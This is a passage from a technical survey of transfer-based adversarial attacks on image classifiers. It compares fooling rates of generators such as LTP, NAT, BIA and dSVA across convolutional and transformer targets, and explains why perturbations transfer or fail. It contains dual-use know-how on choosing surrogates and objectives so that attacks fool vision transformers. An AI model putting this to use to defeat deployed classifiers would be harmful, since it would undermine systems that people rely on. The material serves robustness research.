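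| LeViT | A few convolutions, then attention | 82.2% | 39.5% | 67.5% |
| CrossViT | Attention over patches of two sizes | 82.6% | 12.8% | 19.2% |
| MaxViT | Convolution and attention in every block | 85.5% | 17.7% | 22.9% |

Visformer, LeViT and CrossViT form the most useful comparison because their clean accuracies are within half a percentage point of each other. CrossViT, which relies on attention, is fooled about as often as a plain ViT. Both attacks fool Visformer and LeViT, which begin with convolution, more than three times as often as CrossViT.

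MaxViT is an exception. Every one of its blocks starts with a convolution, yet its 22.9% under NAT is below the transformer average. If more convolution always meant more transfer, its result would be close to Visformer's. One guess is that the position of the convolutions matters, since Visformer's early stages are purely convolutional, whereas MaxViT applies attention from its first stage. MaxViT is also over three points more accurate, which could explain the difference instead, and these results cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

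Some purely convolutional networks resist these attacks better than expected. NAT changes the label on 50.7% of images for RDNet, a modern redesign of DenseNet, compared with 91.0% for the original DenseNet-121. The rate is 49.8% for AlexNet, the oldest network in the study. AlexNet is also the least accurate, at 56.9%, which ought to make its labels easier to change. GAP and BIA do about as well against it as NAT. AlexNet's first filters are 11 pixels wide, compared with 3 for VGG-16, so the two networks may respond to patterns of different sizes, although Nakka and Alahi did not test this. PNasNet and DLA, also convolutional, have clean accuracies within 0.02 points of each other, yet NAT fools one on 63.6% of images and the other on 97.9%.

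Transfer between convolutional networks is also uneven for models other than VGG-16 and images other than photographs. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) measured transfer among convolutional classifiers of medical images. Inception-v3 was the easiest target, with success rates of 81.2% to 82.4% depending on the surrogate, and ResNet-50 was the hardest, with 72.0% to 73.5%. The paper attributes the asymmetry to features specific to each network, even though all of them use convolution. It reports transfer only within each family of architectures, so it does not show how much larger the gap between convolution and attention would be.

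Nakka and Alahi report an average rate of 53.6% for NAT on 18 "hybrid or efficient" networks, more than 18 points above LTP, but that average combines results from at least three kinds of network. ConvNeXt, ConvMixer, EfficientNet, RDNet and ConvFormer are all convolutional. (The results table calls ConvFormer "Conformer", which is the name of a different design that is a hybrid.) MLP-Mixer has neither convolution nor attention, and CrossViT is essentially a transformer. Counting the five convolutional networks as convolutional would lower NAT's average for that category from 84.0% to 78.6%. The gap between convolutional networks and transformers would still exceed 50 points, but 53.6% does not represent the typical result for a network halfway between the two.

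### Accuracy and training as rival explanations

The transformers in the study are newer and mostly more accurate than the convolutional networks. A more accurate network probably has fewer images on which it is undecided, and undecided labels are the easiest to change. The low rates might therefore reflect better classifiers and not the absence of convolution. Nakka and Alahi do not control for this, but they report the clean accuracy of every target, which makes it possible to pair networks that are about equally good:

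| Convolutional target | Transformer | CDA | NAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNetV2-M, 80.0% | ViT-L, 80.0% | 30.2% / 18.1% | 60.6% / 18.1% |
| ConvMixer, 80.8% | ViT-B, 81.1% | 48.6% / 16.8% | 76.1% / 18.0% |
| RegNetX-32GF, 83.6% | CaiT-S24, 84.0% | 79.8% / 17.4% | 91.2% / 27.6% |
| ConvNeXt-B, 84.1% | DeiT-3-B, 84.0% | 48.4% / 15.0% | 70.9% / 20.5% |
| ConvFormer-S36, 84.6% | DaViT, 84.9% | 36.9% / 22.4% | 47.7% / 31.6% |
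| RDNet-B, 85.1% | Swin-B, 85.6% | 26.5% / 18.9% | 50.7% / 28.8% |

*The first two columns give clean accuracy. In each of the last two, the convolutional target's fooling rate comes first.*

The convolutional network is easier to fool in every pair and under both attacks, so accuracy does not explain the gap. The size of the gap is harder to estimate. Under NAT, the difference ranges from 16 points for ConvFormer and DaViT to 64 for RegNet and CaiT. The four convolutional networks in the lower rows have accuracies within 1.5 points of one another, but their fooling rates range from 47.7% to 91.2%, a spread as wide as some of the differences between convolution and attention.

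Training is harder to rule out. Transformers usually need long training on heavily augmented images, which are cropped, recoloured, partly erased or blended together. This may also make a network more robust to a small adversarial texture. Many of the convolutional targets date from before such training became standard. ConvNeXt is the best single check because it is a convolutional network trained with most of the vision transformer recipe. NAT fools it on 70.9% of images, below ResNet-152's 89.1% but 50 points above DeiT-3. If training explained the whole difference, NAT should have fooled ConvNeXt about as rarely as DeiT-3.

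RDNet and ConvFormer suggest the opposite, because both are recent and the attack changes only about half of their labels. Nakka and Alahi took all their targets pretrained from two public collections, so the networks also differ in size, resolution and, in some cases, pretraining data. CAFormer follows the same training recipe as ConvFormer but replaces convolution with attention in the later stages. Attacking both with the same perturbations would separate the effect of architecture from that of training far better than any comparison within this set of 41 targets.

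### The TransferAttack benchmark

These results all depend on a single surrogate and a single budget. TransferAttack, the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, uses a different default surrogate, ResNet-50, and a different budget, 16. Iterative attacks run for 10 rounds with a step size of 1.6 on 1,000 images, and the score is the misclassification rate. The undefended targets are four convolutional networks, including the surrogate, and four networks with attention (ViT, Visformer, PiT and Swin). PiT is a vision transformer that shrinks its grid of tokens from stage to stage, as convolutional networks shrink their feature maps. Swin confines attention to small windows and merges neighbouring patches between stages.

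The table sets five attacks with feature objectives beside four label-loss attacks, with VGG-16 as the convolutional reference:

| Attack | Objective | VGG-16 | ViT | PiT | Visformer | Swin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | Label loss | 57.9% | 14.5% | 22.5% | 26.2% | 28.1% |
| ILA | Features | 68.7% | 12.8% | 23.5% | 31.9% | 32.1% |
| FIA | Features | 71.2% | 12.6% | 19.9% | 33.2% | 33.1% |
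| RPA | Features | 85.8% | 35.9% | 47.5% | 63.4% | 62.1% |
| P2FA | Features | 97.9% | 43.7% | 64.9% | 86.0% | 83.2% |
| BFA | Features | 94.1% | 52.7% | 73.2% | 85.8% | 82.3% |
| GRA | Label loss | 84.6% | 46.3% | 61.9% | 72.9% | 70.9% |
| MEF | Label loss | 95.3% | 68.4% | 80.8% | 88.7% | 88.3% |
| OPS | Label loss | 98.8% | 90.6% | 95.3% | 97.1% | 96.3% |

The two older feature attacks, ILA and FIA, show the same pattern as LTP. ILA is the intermediate-level attack of Huang and colleagues, and FIA suppresses the features that matter most for recognising the object. Both beat MI-FGSM by more than 10 points on VGG-16 but fall slightly behind it on ViT.

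More recent feature attacks do far better. Two of them mostly beat GRA, a strong label-loss attack that averages gradients from several points around the current image. BFA, which tries to separate features specific to the surrogate from those that other networks share, beats GRA on all four attention-based targets. P2FA, which repeatedly disturbs the important features and then works back to the pixels, beats GRA on three and loses narrowly on ViT. Using a feature objective therefore does not prevent attacks built on a convolutional surrogate from working against transformers.

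Attacking features does not seem to be the best way to fool attention-based models. MEF, which looks for perturbations that keep working when they are slightly altered, uses an ordinary label loss and beats every feature attack in the table on every attention-based target. P2FA beats MEF by 2.6 points on VGG-16 but trails it by almost 25 on ViT, so success on another convolutional network is a poor guide to success on a transformer. OPS, which averages gradients over many transformed and randomly perturbed copies of the image, fools ViT on 90.6% of images, while the plain iterative attack with the same loss and surrogate fools it on 7.5%. How the attacker searches matters far more here than the choice between labels and features.

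The attacks in these comparisons all run for the same number of iterations, but MI-FGSM computes one gradient per iteration, while GRA, MEF and OPS compute many. Part of their lead over MI-FGSM therefore comes from extra computation.

All five feature attacks in the table use task information, which is a more serious difficulty. ILA starts from an existing adversarial example, usually one made with a label loss, and increases its effect on the features. FIA weights each feature by its influence on the score for the image's class, and RPA, P2FA and BFA also depend on estimates of how important features are to the classifier. Their results show that attacking the middle layers of a ResNet can damage transformers, but the attacker needed to know what the surrogate was classifying. Wang and colleagues did not test dispersion reduction, which does not use this information.

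The four attention-based targets also differ widely. ViT is the hardest to fool under every attack in the table, and PiT comes next. Swin has no convolutional blocks but is almost as easy to fool as Visformer, which has many. Under P2FA, the two are within 3 points of each other and about 40 points above ViT. Like convolutional networks, Swin favors nearby pixels and shrinks its feature map in stages, so "transformer" may be too broad a category for predicting transfer.

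Adding convolutional surrogates also helps the attacker. When Wang and colleagues built a label-loss attack on ResNet-50, VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception-v3 at once, the misclassification rate rose to 32.2% on ViT, 52.6% on PiT, 67.5% on Visformer and 65.3% on Swin. Each rate is more than double what MI-FGSM achieved on the same target from ResNet-50 alone. A perturbation that has to work on four convolutional networks depends less on the peculiarities of any one, and much of its effect evidently transfers to networks with attention.

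### Why the two studies disagree about LTP

Both studies test LTP, but their results are very different. Nakka and Alahi recorded fooling rates of 11.7% on ViT-B and 17.9% on Swin, while Wang and colleagues report misclassification rates of 53.5% and 94.1%. In Wang and colleagues' tests, LTP also beats the label-loss generator of Naseer and colleagues by 15 points on ViT and 25 on Swin, so the two studies rank feature and label attacks on transformers in opposite order.

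The larger budget must account for part of the 76-point difference on Swin. Naseer and colleagues gained 18 to 19 points on two convolutional networks by raising the budget from 10 to 16. A gain of that size leaves most of the difference unexplained, and the different measures of success cannot account for the rest. The surrogates may also differ. Nakka and Alahi used VGG-16, while the benchmark's default is ResNet-50, but Wang and colleagues do not separately name the surrogate for their generators.

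A third study suggests that the surrogate matters a great deal. Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Transfer Attack*, ran a set of existing attacks from VGG-16, ResNet-50 and ResNet-152, all with a budget of 16 and on the same 1,000 images. In the table each cell gives the success rates from these three surrogates in that order:

| Attack | Objective | ViT-B | Swin-T |
|---|---|---|---|
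| P2FA | Features | 15.2 / 39.4 / 57.7% | 63.4 / 82.5 / 90.0% |
| BFA | Features | 30.4 / 49.5 / 66.6% | 74.8 / 83.4 / 88.1% |
| MFAA | Features | 22.0 / 24.0 / 43.6% | 54.5 / 57.0 / 66.4% |
| ILPD | Features | 32.9 / 46.1 / 55.0% | 79.0 / 66.5 / 71.5% |
| ANDA | Label loss | 24.7 / 42.4 / 50.5% | 63.0 / 66.6 / 74.1% |
| GI-FGSM | Label loss | 16.7 / 15.7 / 27.7% | 49.1 / 36.2 / 49.6% |

On ViT-B, every attack works best when built on ResNet-152, and five of the six work worst when built on VGG-16. Changing only the surrogate almost quadruples P2FA's success rate. The pattern is weaker on Swin-T, where ILPD works best when built on VGG-16. All the surrogates are convolutional, so convolution itself cannot explain the differences between them. ResNets have residual connections, as transformers do, and VGG-16 has none, but ResNet-152 is also much deeper than the other two surrogates and more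 accurate than VGG-16. Shaar and colleagues did not try to separate the effects of these properties.

This limits what we can conclude from NAT's earlier 25.0% average for transformers, because the perturbations came from VGG-16, which looks like an unusually poor surrogate for attacking a ViT. Nakka and Alahi list the single surrogate as a limitation and attribute it to the resources needed to train so many generators. The target's size may also matter. They attacked Swin-B, whereas Shaar and colleagues attacked the smaller Swin-T, on which even VGG-16 perturbations succeeded at least 49% of the time. The larger perturbation budget in the Swin-T tests probably explains some of that success, but nobody has run the same attack on both sizes at both budgets.

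Feature attacks have usually used convolutional surrogates. *Boosting Generative Adversarial Transferability with Self-supervised Vision Transformer Features* (2025) notes this about earlier work and uses transformers as surrogates instead.

Shaar and colleagues' own attack raises the surrogate's label loss by adjusting a compressed code of the image, which a pretrained decoder then turns back into pixels. From VGG-16 it reaches 93.7% on ViT-B, more than from ResNet-50 (71.3%) or ResNet-152 (81.7%). However, the attack does not strictly respect the budget. It adds a penalty equal to 10 times the average amount by which pixels exceed the limit, on a scale of 0 to 1, but never clips them, even in the final image sent to the target. An average excess of 13 levels on the usual scale of 0 to 255 would add a penalty of only about 0.5, which a modest rise in the cross-entropy could outweigh. The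 93.7% seems to contradict the verdict on VGG-16, but it may come partly from larger changes to the image and is not directly comparable with rates from attacks that stay within 16 levels.

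## Why the effect weakens between convolution and attention

Perturbations built on VGG-16 fool most convolutional classifiers on most images, but the older attacks change a plain ViT's label on fewer than one image in five. Unlike VGG-16, a ViT cuts the image into separate patches, mixes the patches by self-attention, and adds each layer's output to a running total, often called the residual stream. Any of these steps might weaken a small texture repeated across the image. LTP's perturbation is a useful example for tracing these steps because Nakka and Alahi examined what it does inside the surrogate.

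### One texture and a few channels

Nakka and Alahi found that LTP leaves about 83% of the channels in VGG-16's attacked layer almost unchanged and mainly disrupts those that respond to circular textures. Of the disrupted channels, one changed a great deal and a handful changed moderately. These circular textures are also visible in LTP's perturbation.

LTP may favour large changes to a few channels because it maximises squared distance. Moving one channel by 10 units adds 100 to the score, while moving ten channels by 1 unit each adds only 10. A generator that has to work on every image can therefore gain a lot from a pattern that strongly changes a few channels.

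To see why this limits transfer, suppose that the target's evidence for a class changes by

Δy = Σ wₖ Δₖ,

where Δₖ is the change in the target's k-th feature and wₖ is the weight that later layers give to it. With LTP, most of the effect has to come from features that respond to circular textures. If the target has no such feature, the relevant Δₖ is small. If it has one but the later layers make little use of it, wₖ is small. In both cases the label is likely to survive. Nakka and Alahi likewise conclude that LTP's transfer depends on whether the target contains this one concept and how much it matters there.

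The evidence about the targets is indirect. Channels were recorded only in VGG-16, so the idea that ViTs lack or ignore the circular feature is inferred from low fooling rates. The choice of feature clearly matters, since the generator for channel 391 was the most effective against 23 of the 41 targets and other generators were best against the rest. But none of the 40 generators worked well on ViT-B, so a badly chosen feature can't be the whole explanation.

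### From sliding filters to patches

Each unit in VGG-16's attacked layer responds to a window 60 pixels wide, and neighbouring windows start 8 pixels apart. Because the windows overlap so much, a repeated texture lines up with the filter in many places. A ViT-B with 16-pixel patches instead multiplies each patch by one fixed matrix, E, so adding a perturbation δ to a patch adds exactly Eδ to its token. The matrix turns 768 pixel values (16 × 16 pixels in three colours) into 768 numbers, so it need not discard information, but it can shrink some patterns and enlarge others.

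How the texture lines up with the patches also matters. Vertical stripes whose brightness follows a sine wave look identical in every patch if they repeat every 8 pixels, so they shift every token by the same vector. If they repeat every 12 pixels, they start a third of a cycle further on in each successive patch. They then shift neighbouring tokens by different vectors, and the shifts of any three patches in a row add up to zero. VGG-16 sets negative responses to zero after each filter, so opposite responses cancel less completely.

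Kitessa and Zhao (2026), in *Beyond Compression*, tested how much fine detail can be read from three pretrained ViTs at different depths. They fitted linear predictors from the internal features to the share of an image's energy in each of 12 frequency bands, ranging from gradual changes across the image (low) to fine detail (high). Just after the patch embedding, the correlation between predicted and true shares averaged 0.26 to 0.42, depending on the model and dataset, and was highest in the lowest band. Halfway through the network, it averaged 0.71 to 0.76 and was high in every band.

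Kitessa and Zhao describe the patch embedding as a low-pass filter, which weakens high frequencies. The fine detail must still be present in the tokens, though, because later layers can't recover detail that an earlier layer has destroyed. The low early scores may also be partly due to the method, because Kitessa and Zhao averaged all the tokens before fitting the first predictor. Averaging cancels patterns such as the 12-pixel stripes regardless of what the embedding does to them.

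In *Similarity of Neural Architectures using Adversarial Attack Transferability*, Hwang, Han and colleagues (2022) provide more direct evidence that the input layer affects transfer. They tested every pair of 69 ImageNet classifiers in both directions, using a label-loss attack with a budget of 8. All the networks had 79% to 83% accuracy, which largely rules out accuracy as a rival explanation. They estimated that, of 13 design features, the base architecture (convolutional, transformer or MLP) best predicted transfer. The design of the input layer mattered about as much as the presence of attention.

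When Hwang and colleagues sorted the networks into ten groups by mutual transfer, some of the groups cut across the usual categories:

- ViT-S and DeiT fell in with ResMLP-S24 and gMLP-S, which use 16-pixel patches but have fully connected layers in place of attention.
- Swin-T fell in with ConvNeXt-T, a convolutional network. Both start with 4-pixel patches.
- A ViT-B with 32-pixel patches fell in with several convolutional networks, which a simple account based on patches would not predict.

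Designers tend to choose patches, normalisation and activation functions together, so comparing the groups cannot isolate the effect of any one of them. The comparison does suggest that a network without attention can share much of a ViT's vulnerability.

Hwang and colleagues also compared differently trained copies of the same architecture. Converted from their logarithmic scale, the average success rates are roughly these:

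| What differs between the two networks | ResNet-50 | ViT-S |
|---|---|---|
| Random initialisation | 69% | 67% |
| Optimiser settings | 57% | 68% |
| Training regime | 26% | 31% |

Across the 69 architectures, the corresponding figure is about 15%. Hwang and colleagues conclude that architecture matters more than training. But the 69 networks also differ in training, and changing only the training regime accounts for most of the drop from 69% or 67% to 15%. This comparison probably overstates the usual effect of training, because the regimes included self-supervised learning, a bigger change than most of the training differences among the 69 networks. Even so, some of the gap between VGG-16 and a ViT may come from training rather than from the layers themselves.

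### Attention as an average

In each attention head, the output for token j is a weighted average,

zⱼ = Σ aᵢⱼ vᵢ,

where vᵢ is computed from token i and the weights aᵢⱼ are positive and sum to 1. Averaging removes differences between tokens. If a head gives equal weight to three neighbouring patches, the 12-pixel stripes disappear from its output, while the 8-pixel stripes pass through at full strength. (This ignores normalisation and any effect of the stripes on the weights themselves.)

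Attention doesn't weaken every repeated texture. The 8-pixel stripes are fine detail in the image, but they are constant across the grid of tokens, which is the lowest possible frequency. Attention's low-pass filtering acts across tokens, so it doesn't follow that ViTs ignore fine texture in the image, as is commonly argued. Nakka and Alahi do not report how LTP's circles are spaced relative to a 16-pixel grid, so it is unclear how much averaging across tokens would weaken the pattern.

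The low-pass account has fairly good support. Park and Kim (2022), in *How Do Vision Transformers Work?*, found that attention layers almost always reduced the high frequencies in a ViT's feature maps, while the fully connected layers between them increased them. In the early layers, however, attention also increased high frequencies, which matters here because a perturbation to the input passes through those layers first. *Anti-Oversmoothing in Deep Vision Transformers via the Fourier Domain Analysis* (2022) proved that attention blocks can act only as low-pass filters. It also proved that residual connections and fully connected layers slow the loss of high frequencies but amplify all frequencies alike.

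More recent work mostly agrees. *Frequency-Dynamic Attention Modulation for Dense Prediction* (2025) also reports that standard attention is strongly low-pass and has trouble fitting other kinds of filter. *Frequency-Aware Token Reduction for Efficient Vision Transformer* (2025) adds a qualification by splitting the table of attention weights A for n tokens into two parts:

A = (1/n)11ᵀ + (A − (1/n)11ᵀ).

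The first part gives every token the plain average of all tokens. The second carries the differences between tokens and acts as a high-pass filter. How much of a varying texture survives therefore depends on how far a head's weights are from uniform.

How far a ViT's early attention heads reach across the image depends partly on training. In *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021) measured this distance for each head. In ViTs trained on 300 million images, some early heads attended mostly to nearby patches and others attended across the whole image. In large ViTs trained only on ImageNet, the early heads did not learn to attend locally. One ViT could therefore average a texture mostly locally, while another with the same architecture averages the same texture mostly globally.

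### The residual stream and the matching layers

The residual stream carries a copy of whatever the patch embedding put into a token, including the texture, around the attention and fully connected layers. It is therefore the least likely of the three steps to weaken the perturbation directly. It may still limit the damage, because it also carries the token's undisturbed content to later layers.

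Raghu and colleagues found that the features residual connections carry past each layer were much larger, relative to what the layer added, in a ViT than in ResNet-50. In the ViT, each layer changed the patch tokens substantially in the first half of the network and much less in the second. When they trained ViTs without the residual connections in one block, the features before that block no longer resembled those after it. These experiments used clean images, so they show a route a perturbation could take but don't measure how much of it reaches later layers. Residual connections also can't explain the general difference between ViTs and convolutional networks, since ResNets have them and are easy to fool.

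The same study bears on whether a ViT has features like those LTP disrupts. Raghu and colleagues compared layers using centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures how closely the pattern of similarities between images in one layer matches that in another. The lower half of a ResNet's layers resembled roughly the first quarter of a ViT's, and the upper half resembled about the next third. The last third of the ViT was less like any part of the ResNet. Within the ViT's first block, the output of the most local heads was closest to early ResNet features, and the similarity fell steadily as attention distance increased.

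Given these results, at least some convolutional features probably have counterparts in a ViT, but the results do not show that those counterparts are vulnerable to the same texture. Two layers can represent the same photographs as similar and still respond very differently to a faint artificial pattern that no photograph contains.

### The frequencies that attacks use

Early experiments suggested that convolutional networks depend more on fine detail than vision transformers do. Park and Kim added random noise in one frequency band at a time and found that ResNet was vulnerable to high-frequency noise and ViT to low-frequency noise. *What do Vision Transformers Learn?* (2022) removed high frequencies from ImageNet photographs and also found that convolutional networks depended on them more.

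Random noise is a weak guide to deliberate attacks, so *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers in the Spectral Perspective* (Kim, Kim and Lee, 2022) tests attacks that alter an image's frequencies directly. A Fourier transform describes an image as a sum of waves, each with a magnitude (its strength) and a phase (the position of its crests). Kim and colleagues altered the phases to raise the classifier's error. Restricting the changes to the highest frequency band made the attack on ResNet-50 stronger than allowing changes to every band, but on ViT-B it produced the weakest version they tried. They also combined the magnitudes of one photograph with the phases of another. ViT-B assigned the label of the photograph that supplied the phases in 33.9% of cases, compared with 2.0% for ResNet-50.

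Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*, reached a similar result by filtering. They attacked each network directly, removed the high frequencies from the attacked images, and then restored them gradually. With only the lowest frequencies kept, convolutional networks were almost as accurate on attacked images as on clean ones. As more frequencies were restored, their accuracy on attacked images rose to about 40%, then fell to zero once the higher frequencies returned. On ViTs, accuracy at low frequencies was already 10 to 20 points lower for attacked images than for clean ones. The pattern held for four attacks and three datasets of small images.

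If perturbations built on convolutional networks are mostly high-frequency, and ViTs are most vulnerable at low and middle frequencies, the perturbations would transfer poorly to ViTs. But both studies built each perturbation on the network they were attacking, so their results show where each kind of network is vulnerable but not which part of a VGG-16 perturbation fails on a ViT. Splitting LTP's texture into frequency bands and testing each band on a ViT would address that directly.

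Frequency preferences also depend on training. Kim and colleagues found that DeiT-S, when trained partly to imitate a convolutional network, behaved more like a ResNet than the other transformers did. Without this training, it was more vulnerable to the phase attack, like the other transformers. A preference for low frequencies also does not make ViTs safer overall. In the same study, ViTs were at least as robust as ResNets to pixel attacks strong enough to succeed on most images, but more vulnerable to attacks that altered phases or magnitudes. The review *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026) adds that early claims of ViT robustness often came from comparing large, heavily pretrained transformers with smaller convolutional networks.

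### Shuffling the surrogate's features

All of this evidence about transfer from a convolutional surrogate is observational. Wu and Luo (2025), in *Enabling Heterogeneous Adversarial Transferability via Feature Permutation Attacks*, instead changed the surrogate and measured the effect on the targets. They argue that convolutional surrogates transfer badly to ViTs and MLPs because convolution captures too little of the long-range structure those networks rely on. They therefore rearrange features inside the surrogate while building the perturbation.

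The surrogate is ResNet-50, the budget is 8, and each attack runs for 50 rounds. In each round, an extra layer rearranges positions within some feature maps before the next convolution. One version shuffles positions at random across the whole map, and the other, neighbour permutation, swaps each value with one of its four neighbours. The attack otherwise uses an ordinary label loss, so the experiment tests what limits transfer from convolutional surrogates in general and provides little evidence about feature objectives.

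The table gives success rates on 5,000 images that Wu and Luo selected as correctly classified, including averages over the seven convolutional, four transformer and three MLP targets:

| Attack | DenseNet121 | ViT-B | Mixer-B | Convolutional | Transformers | MLPs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 49.4% | 4.4% | 8.8% | 34.3% | 4.3% | 7.9% |
| MI-FGSM | 58.6% | 6.8% | 11.6% | 44.2% | 6.8% | 11.3% |
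| DIM | 70.3% | 10.5% | 15.7% | 55.4% | 11.0% | 15.3% |
| Random permutation | 66.6% | 16.4% | 18.5% | 50.1% | 16.1% | 19.0% |
| Neighbour permutation | 75.4% | 25.4% | 30.2% | 60.4% | 25.5% | 30.8% |

Both permutation attacks build on I-FGSM, the plain iterative attack, without momentum, so the fair comparison for ViT-B is 4.4% without permutation and 25.4% with it. Adding neighbour permutation to MI-FGSM raises its success rate on ViT-B from 6.8% to 28.0%. In both cases, changing only the surrogate's internal features adds about 21 points, and Wu and Luo report almost no extra running time. Much of the original failure evidently came from how the attacker used ResNet-50, rather than from a fixed limit on how well attacks transfer from a convolutional network to a ViT.

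The long-range explanation fits these results less well. If the attack worked by connecting distant parts of the image, random shuffling should do better than swapping neighbours, but it does worse on all 14 targets. Wu and Luo report overall averages of 45.6% for neighbour permutation and 37.7% for random permutation, although the 14 individual rates average 44.1% and 33.7%. They say that both versions create long-range connections, but swapping neighbours in the early layers of ResNet-50 moves a feature only about 4 to 8 pixels in a 224-pixel image, which is less than the width of one ViT patch.

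The two versions differ in more than distance. Neighbour permutation acts after the second convolutional block, on 60% of channels with a probability of 0.5. Random permutation acts after the fifth, on 30% of channels with a probability of 0.2. Wu and Luo varied these settings and found that neighbour permutation worked well throughout, while random permutation worked well only when it affected few channels. They infer that random permutation destroys the structure of the features. That damage could hide a benefit from longer range, so random permutation's worse results do not rule out the explanation.

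Neighbour permutation adds 20.8 points on Swin-B and 21.0 on ViT-B, even though Swin's attention is local and a lack of long-range structure in the surrogate ought to matter less there. It also adds 26 points on the convolutional targets, which do not have the long-range connections that the method is supposed to imitate. In relative terms the transformers gain far more, because their success rates start so low. The odds of success rise almost eightfold on transformers and threefold on convolutional networks, so how strongly these gains favour Wu and Luo's account depends on whether they are measured in percentage points or odds.

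A simpler explanation is that the swaps prevent the perturbation from overfitting to one surrogate. Each round uses a slightly different version of ResNet-50, so only a pattern that still works after small changes in position keeps improving. Wu and Luo offer a version of this explanation, an "implicit ensemble effect", for the gains on convolutional targets. This would also explain why small swaps work better than large ones, since small swaps vary the surrogate without ruining its features.

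Neighbour swapping was used earlier to reduce overfitting. In *Local Feature Swapping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, which Wu and Luo cite, Bertoin and Rachelson (2022) swapped neighbouring features while training networks to play video games, to help them cope with unfamiliar levels. Local swaps worked better than long-range ones there too. In image classification, the method raised a small VGG network's test accuracy on ten ImageNet classes from 74.7% to 83.8%. The parallel is only suggestive, because Bertoin and Rachelson used swaps to train a network rather than to build a perturbation, and they moved all channels together.

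Reduced overfitting may not explain everything either. DIM's random image transformations also vary what the surrogate receives, yet DIM beats random permutation by 5 points on convolutional targets and loses by 5 on transformers. If both methods reduced overfitting in the same way, the better one should win on both kinds of target. Shuffling positions inside the network seems to remove something specific to convolutional surrogates that transforming the image leaves in place. An attacker could test whether this is the surrogates' short range by varying only the distance of the swaps, keeping the layer and the share of channels fixed. If Wu and Luo's explanation is right, success on ViTs should rise with distance, at least until the shuffling destroys the features.

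## What happens when the perturbation is built on a transformer or a robust network

Most of the perturbations discussed so far came from convolutional classifiers trained in the standard way. Their low success on vision transformers could mean that disrupting features is a poor way to attack a transformer, or only that the attackers chose the wrong surrogate. To find out which, researchers have built perturbations on transformers and on adversarially trained convolutional networks.

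### dSVA and its two transformers

*Boosting Generative Adversarial Transferability with Self-supervised Vision Transformer Features*, an ICCV 2025 paper, introduces a generator called dSVA. It uses two surrogates, both ViT-B networks trained on ImageNet images without labels. DINO was trained to produce matching outputs for different views of the same image, and MAE was trained to reconstruct missing patches. The paper argues that DINO mainly captures overall shape and MAE local texture, so disrupting both should harm a wider range of targets.

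dSVA does not use labels in its generator's score or depend on them through its surrogate. BIA, LTP and dispersion reduction also use scores without labels, but they depend on labels indirectly because their usual surrogates are trained classifiers.

The attack also targets a different kind of feature. In each attention head, every token produces a query and a key as well as the value that the head averages. Each of these is a list of numbers. The weight that token j gives to token i depends on how well j's query matches i's key:

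aᵢⱼ = softmaxᵢ( qⱼ · kᵢ / √d ),

where d is the length of the lists and the softmax turns the matches into the head's averaging weights. Earlier feature attacks disrupt the whole output of a layer, but dSVA disrupts only DINO's keys and MAE's queries. Training repeats these steps:

1. Run a clean image x through the generator and clip the output to a budget of 10, which gives x′.
2. Run x and x′ through both surrogates, and record DINO's keys and MAE's queries in the second-to-last layer.
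3. For the clean image, find how much attention each patch receives from the class token, an extra token that gathers information about the whole image. Averaging this over the attention heads gives a map, S.
4. Multiply each patch's keys or queries by its value in S, so that the patches the surrogate attends to most count for more.
5. Compute the cosine similarity between the clean and perturbed features in each surrogate, and average the two results.
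6. Adjust the generator's weights to lower that average.

With K for DINO's keys, Q for MAE's queries and ⊙ for multiplication patch by patch, the generator minimises

L = ½ cos( S₁ ⊙ K(x), S₁ ⊙ K(x′) ) + ½ cos( S₂ ⊙ Q(x), S₂ ⊙ Q(x′) ).

The paper also multiplies both maps by 100, but this constant factor cancels out of the cosine similarity. The maps would cancel too if the similarity were computed separately for each patch, so they matter only when it is computed over all patches at once.

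### Changing the surrogate and the objective

The same paper rebuilt two older generators, BIA and the label-loss generator CDA, on an ordinary ViT-B trained with labels. All the generators in the table have the same architecture and a perturbation budget of 10, and the scores are fooling rates on 1,000 images. The last two columns are averages. The five targets with attention are Swin-B, MaxViT, PiT-B, Visformer and LeViT.

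| Attack | Surrogate | ResNet-50 | Swin-B | MaxViT | MLP-Mixer | 6 convolutional | 5 with attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIA | VGG-19 | 74.3% | 19.4% | 15.3% | 27.5% | 79.7% | 23.5% |
| BIA | ViT-B | 21.8% | 8.9% | 5.5% | 40.7% | 34.5% | 13.2% |
| CDA | VGG-19 | 69.2% | 16.5% | 14.6% | 23.0% | 69.8% | 20.6% |
| CDA | ViT-B | 74.3% | 62.1% | 33.1% | 80.6% | 84.7% | 63.6% |
| dSVA | DINO | 57.6% | 33.1% | 21.3% | 78.8% | 78.8% | 45.9% |
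| dSVA | MAE | 78.1% | 47.4% | 31.9% | 56.6% | 83.4% | 48.1% |
| dSVA | DINO and MAE | 81.7% | 59.8% | 41.3% | 85.4% | 91.7% | 63.6% |

The joint version of dSVA, a feature attack, works well against transformers without any labels. On the targets with attention, it averages 40 points higher than BIA built on VGG-19. It also fools the convolutional targets on 91.7% of images, although neither of its surrogates is convolutional.

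A transformer surrogate does not help every attack, however. Moving BIA from VGG-19 to ViT-B made it weaker against every target in the table except MLP-Mixer. Its 21.8% on ResNet-50 is close to the 18% that random noise with the same budget achieved in the earlier test of CDA, although that test used different images. The same move made CDA, which trains its generator with a label loss, much stronger. Its average tripled on the targets with attention and rose by 15 points on the convolutional ones.

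CDA's results also weaken the paper's main conclusion, that supervised surrogates limit attacks on transformers. On the targets with attention, CDA with one supervised ViT does as well as dSVA with two self-supervised ones. Across all 12 targets, CDA averages 75.6%, while dSVA averages 65.1% with DINO alone, 66.4% with MAE alone and 79.5% with both. The conclusion may still hold for feature objectives, but label-loss attacks evidently don't need a self-supervised surrogate.

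Even the strongest generators remain more effective against convolutional networks, by 28 points for joint dSVA and 21 for CDA on ViT-B. The iterative label-loss attack MI-FGSM, built on the same ViT-B, shows no such gap, averaging 43.1% on the convolutional targets and 42.9% on those with attention. One possible reason for the generators' gap is that they are all convolutional and may favour repeated local patterns, which convolutional targets detect well. Nobody has tested this by training a transformer generator with the same scores.

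### Which parts of dSVA matter

BIA and dSVA both lower a cosine similarity, but they differ in almost everything else. The dSVA paper varies some of these choices one at a time, mostly reporting the results as graphs:

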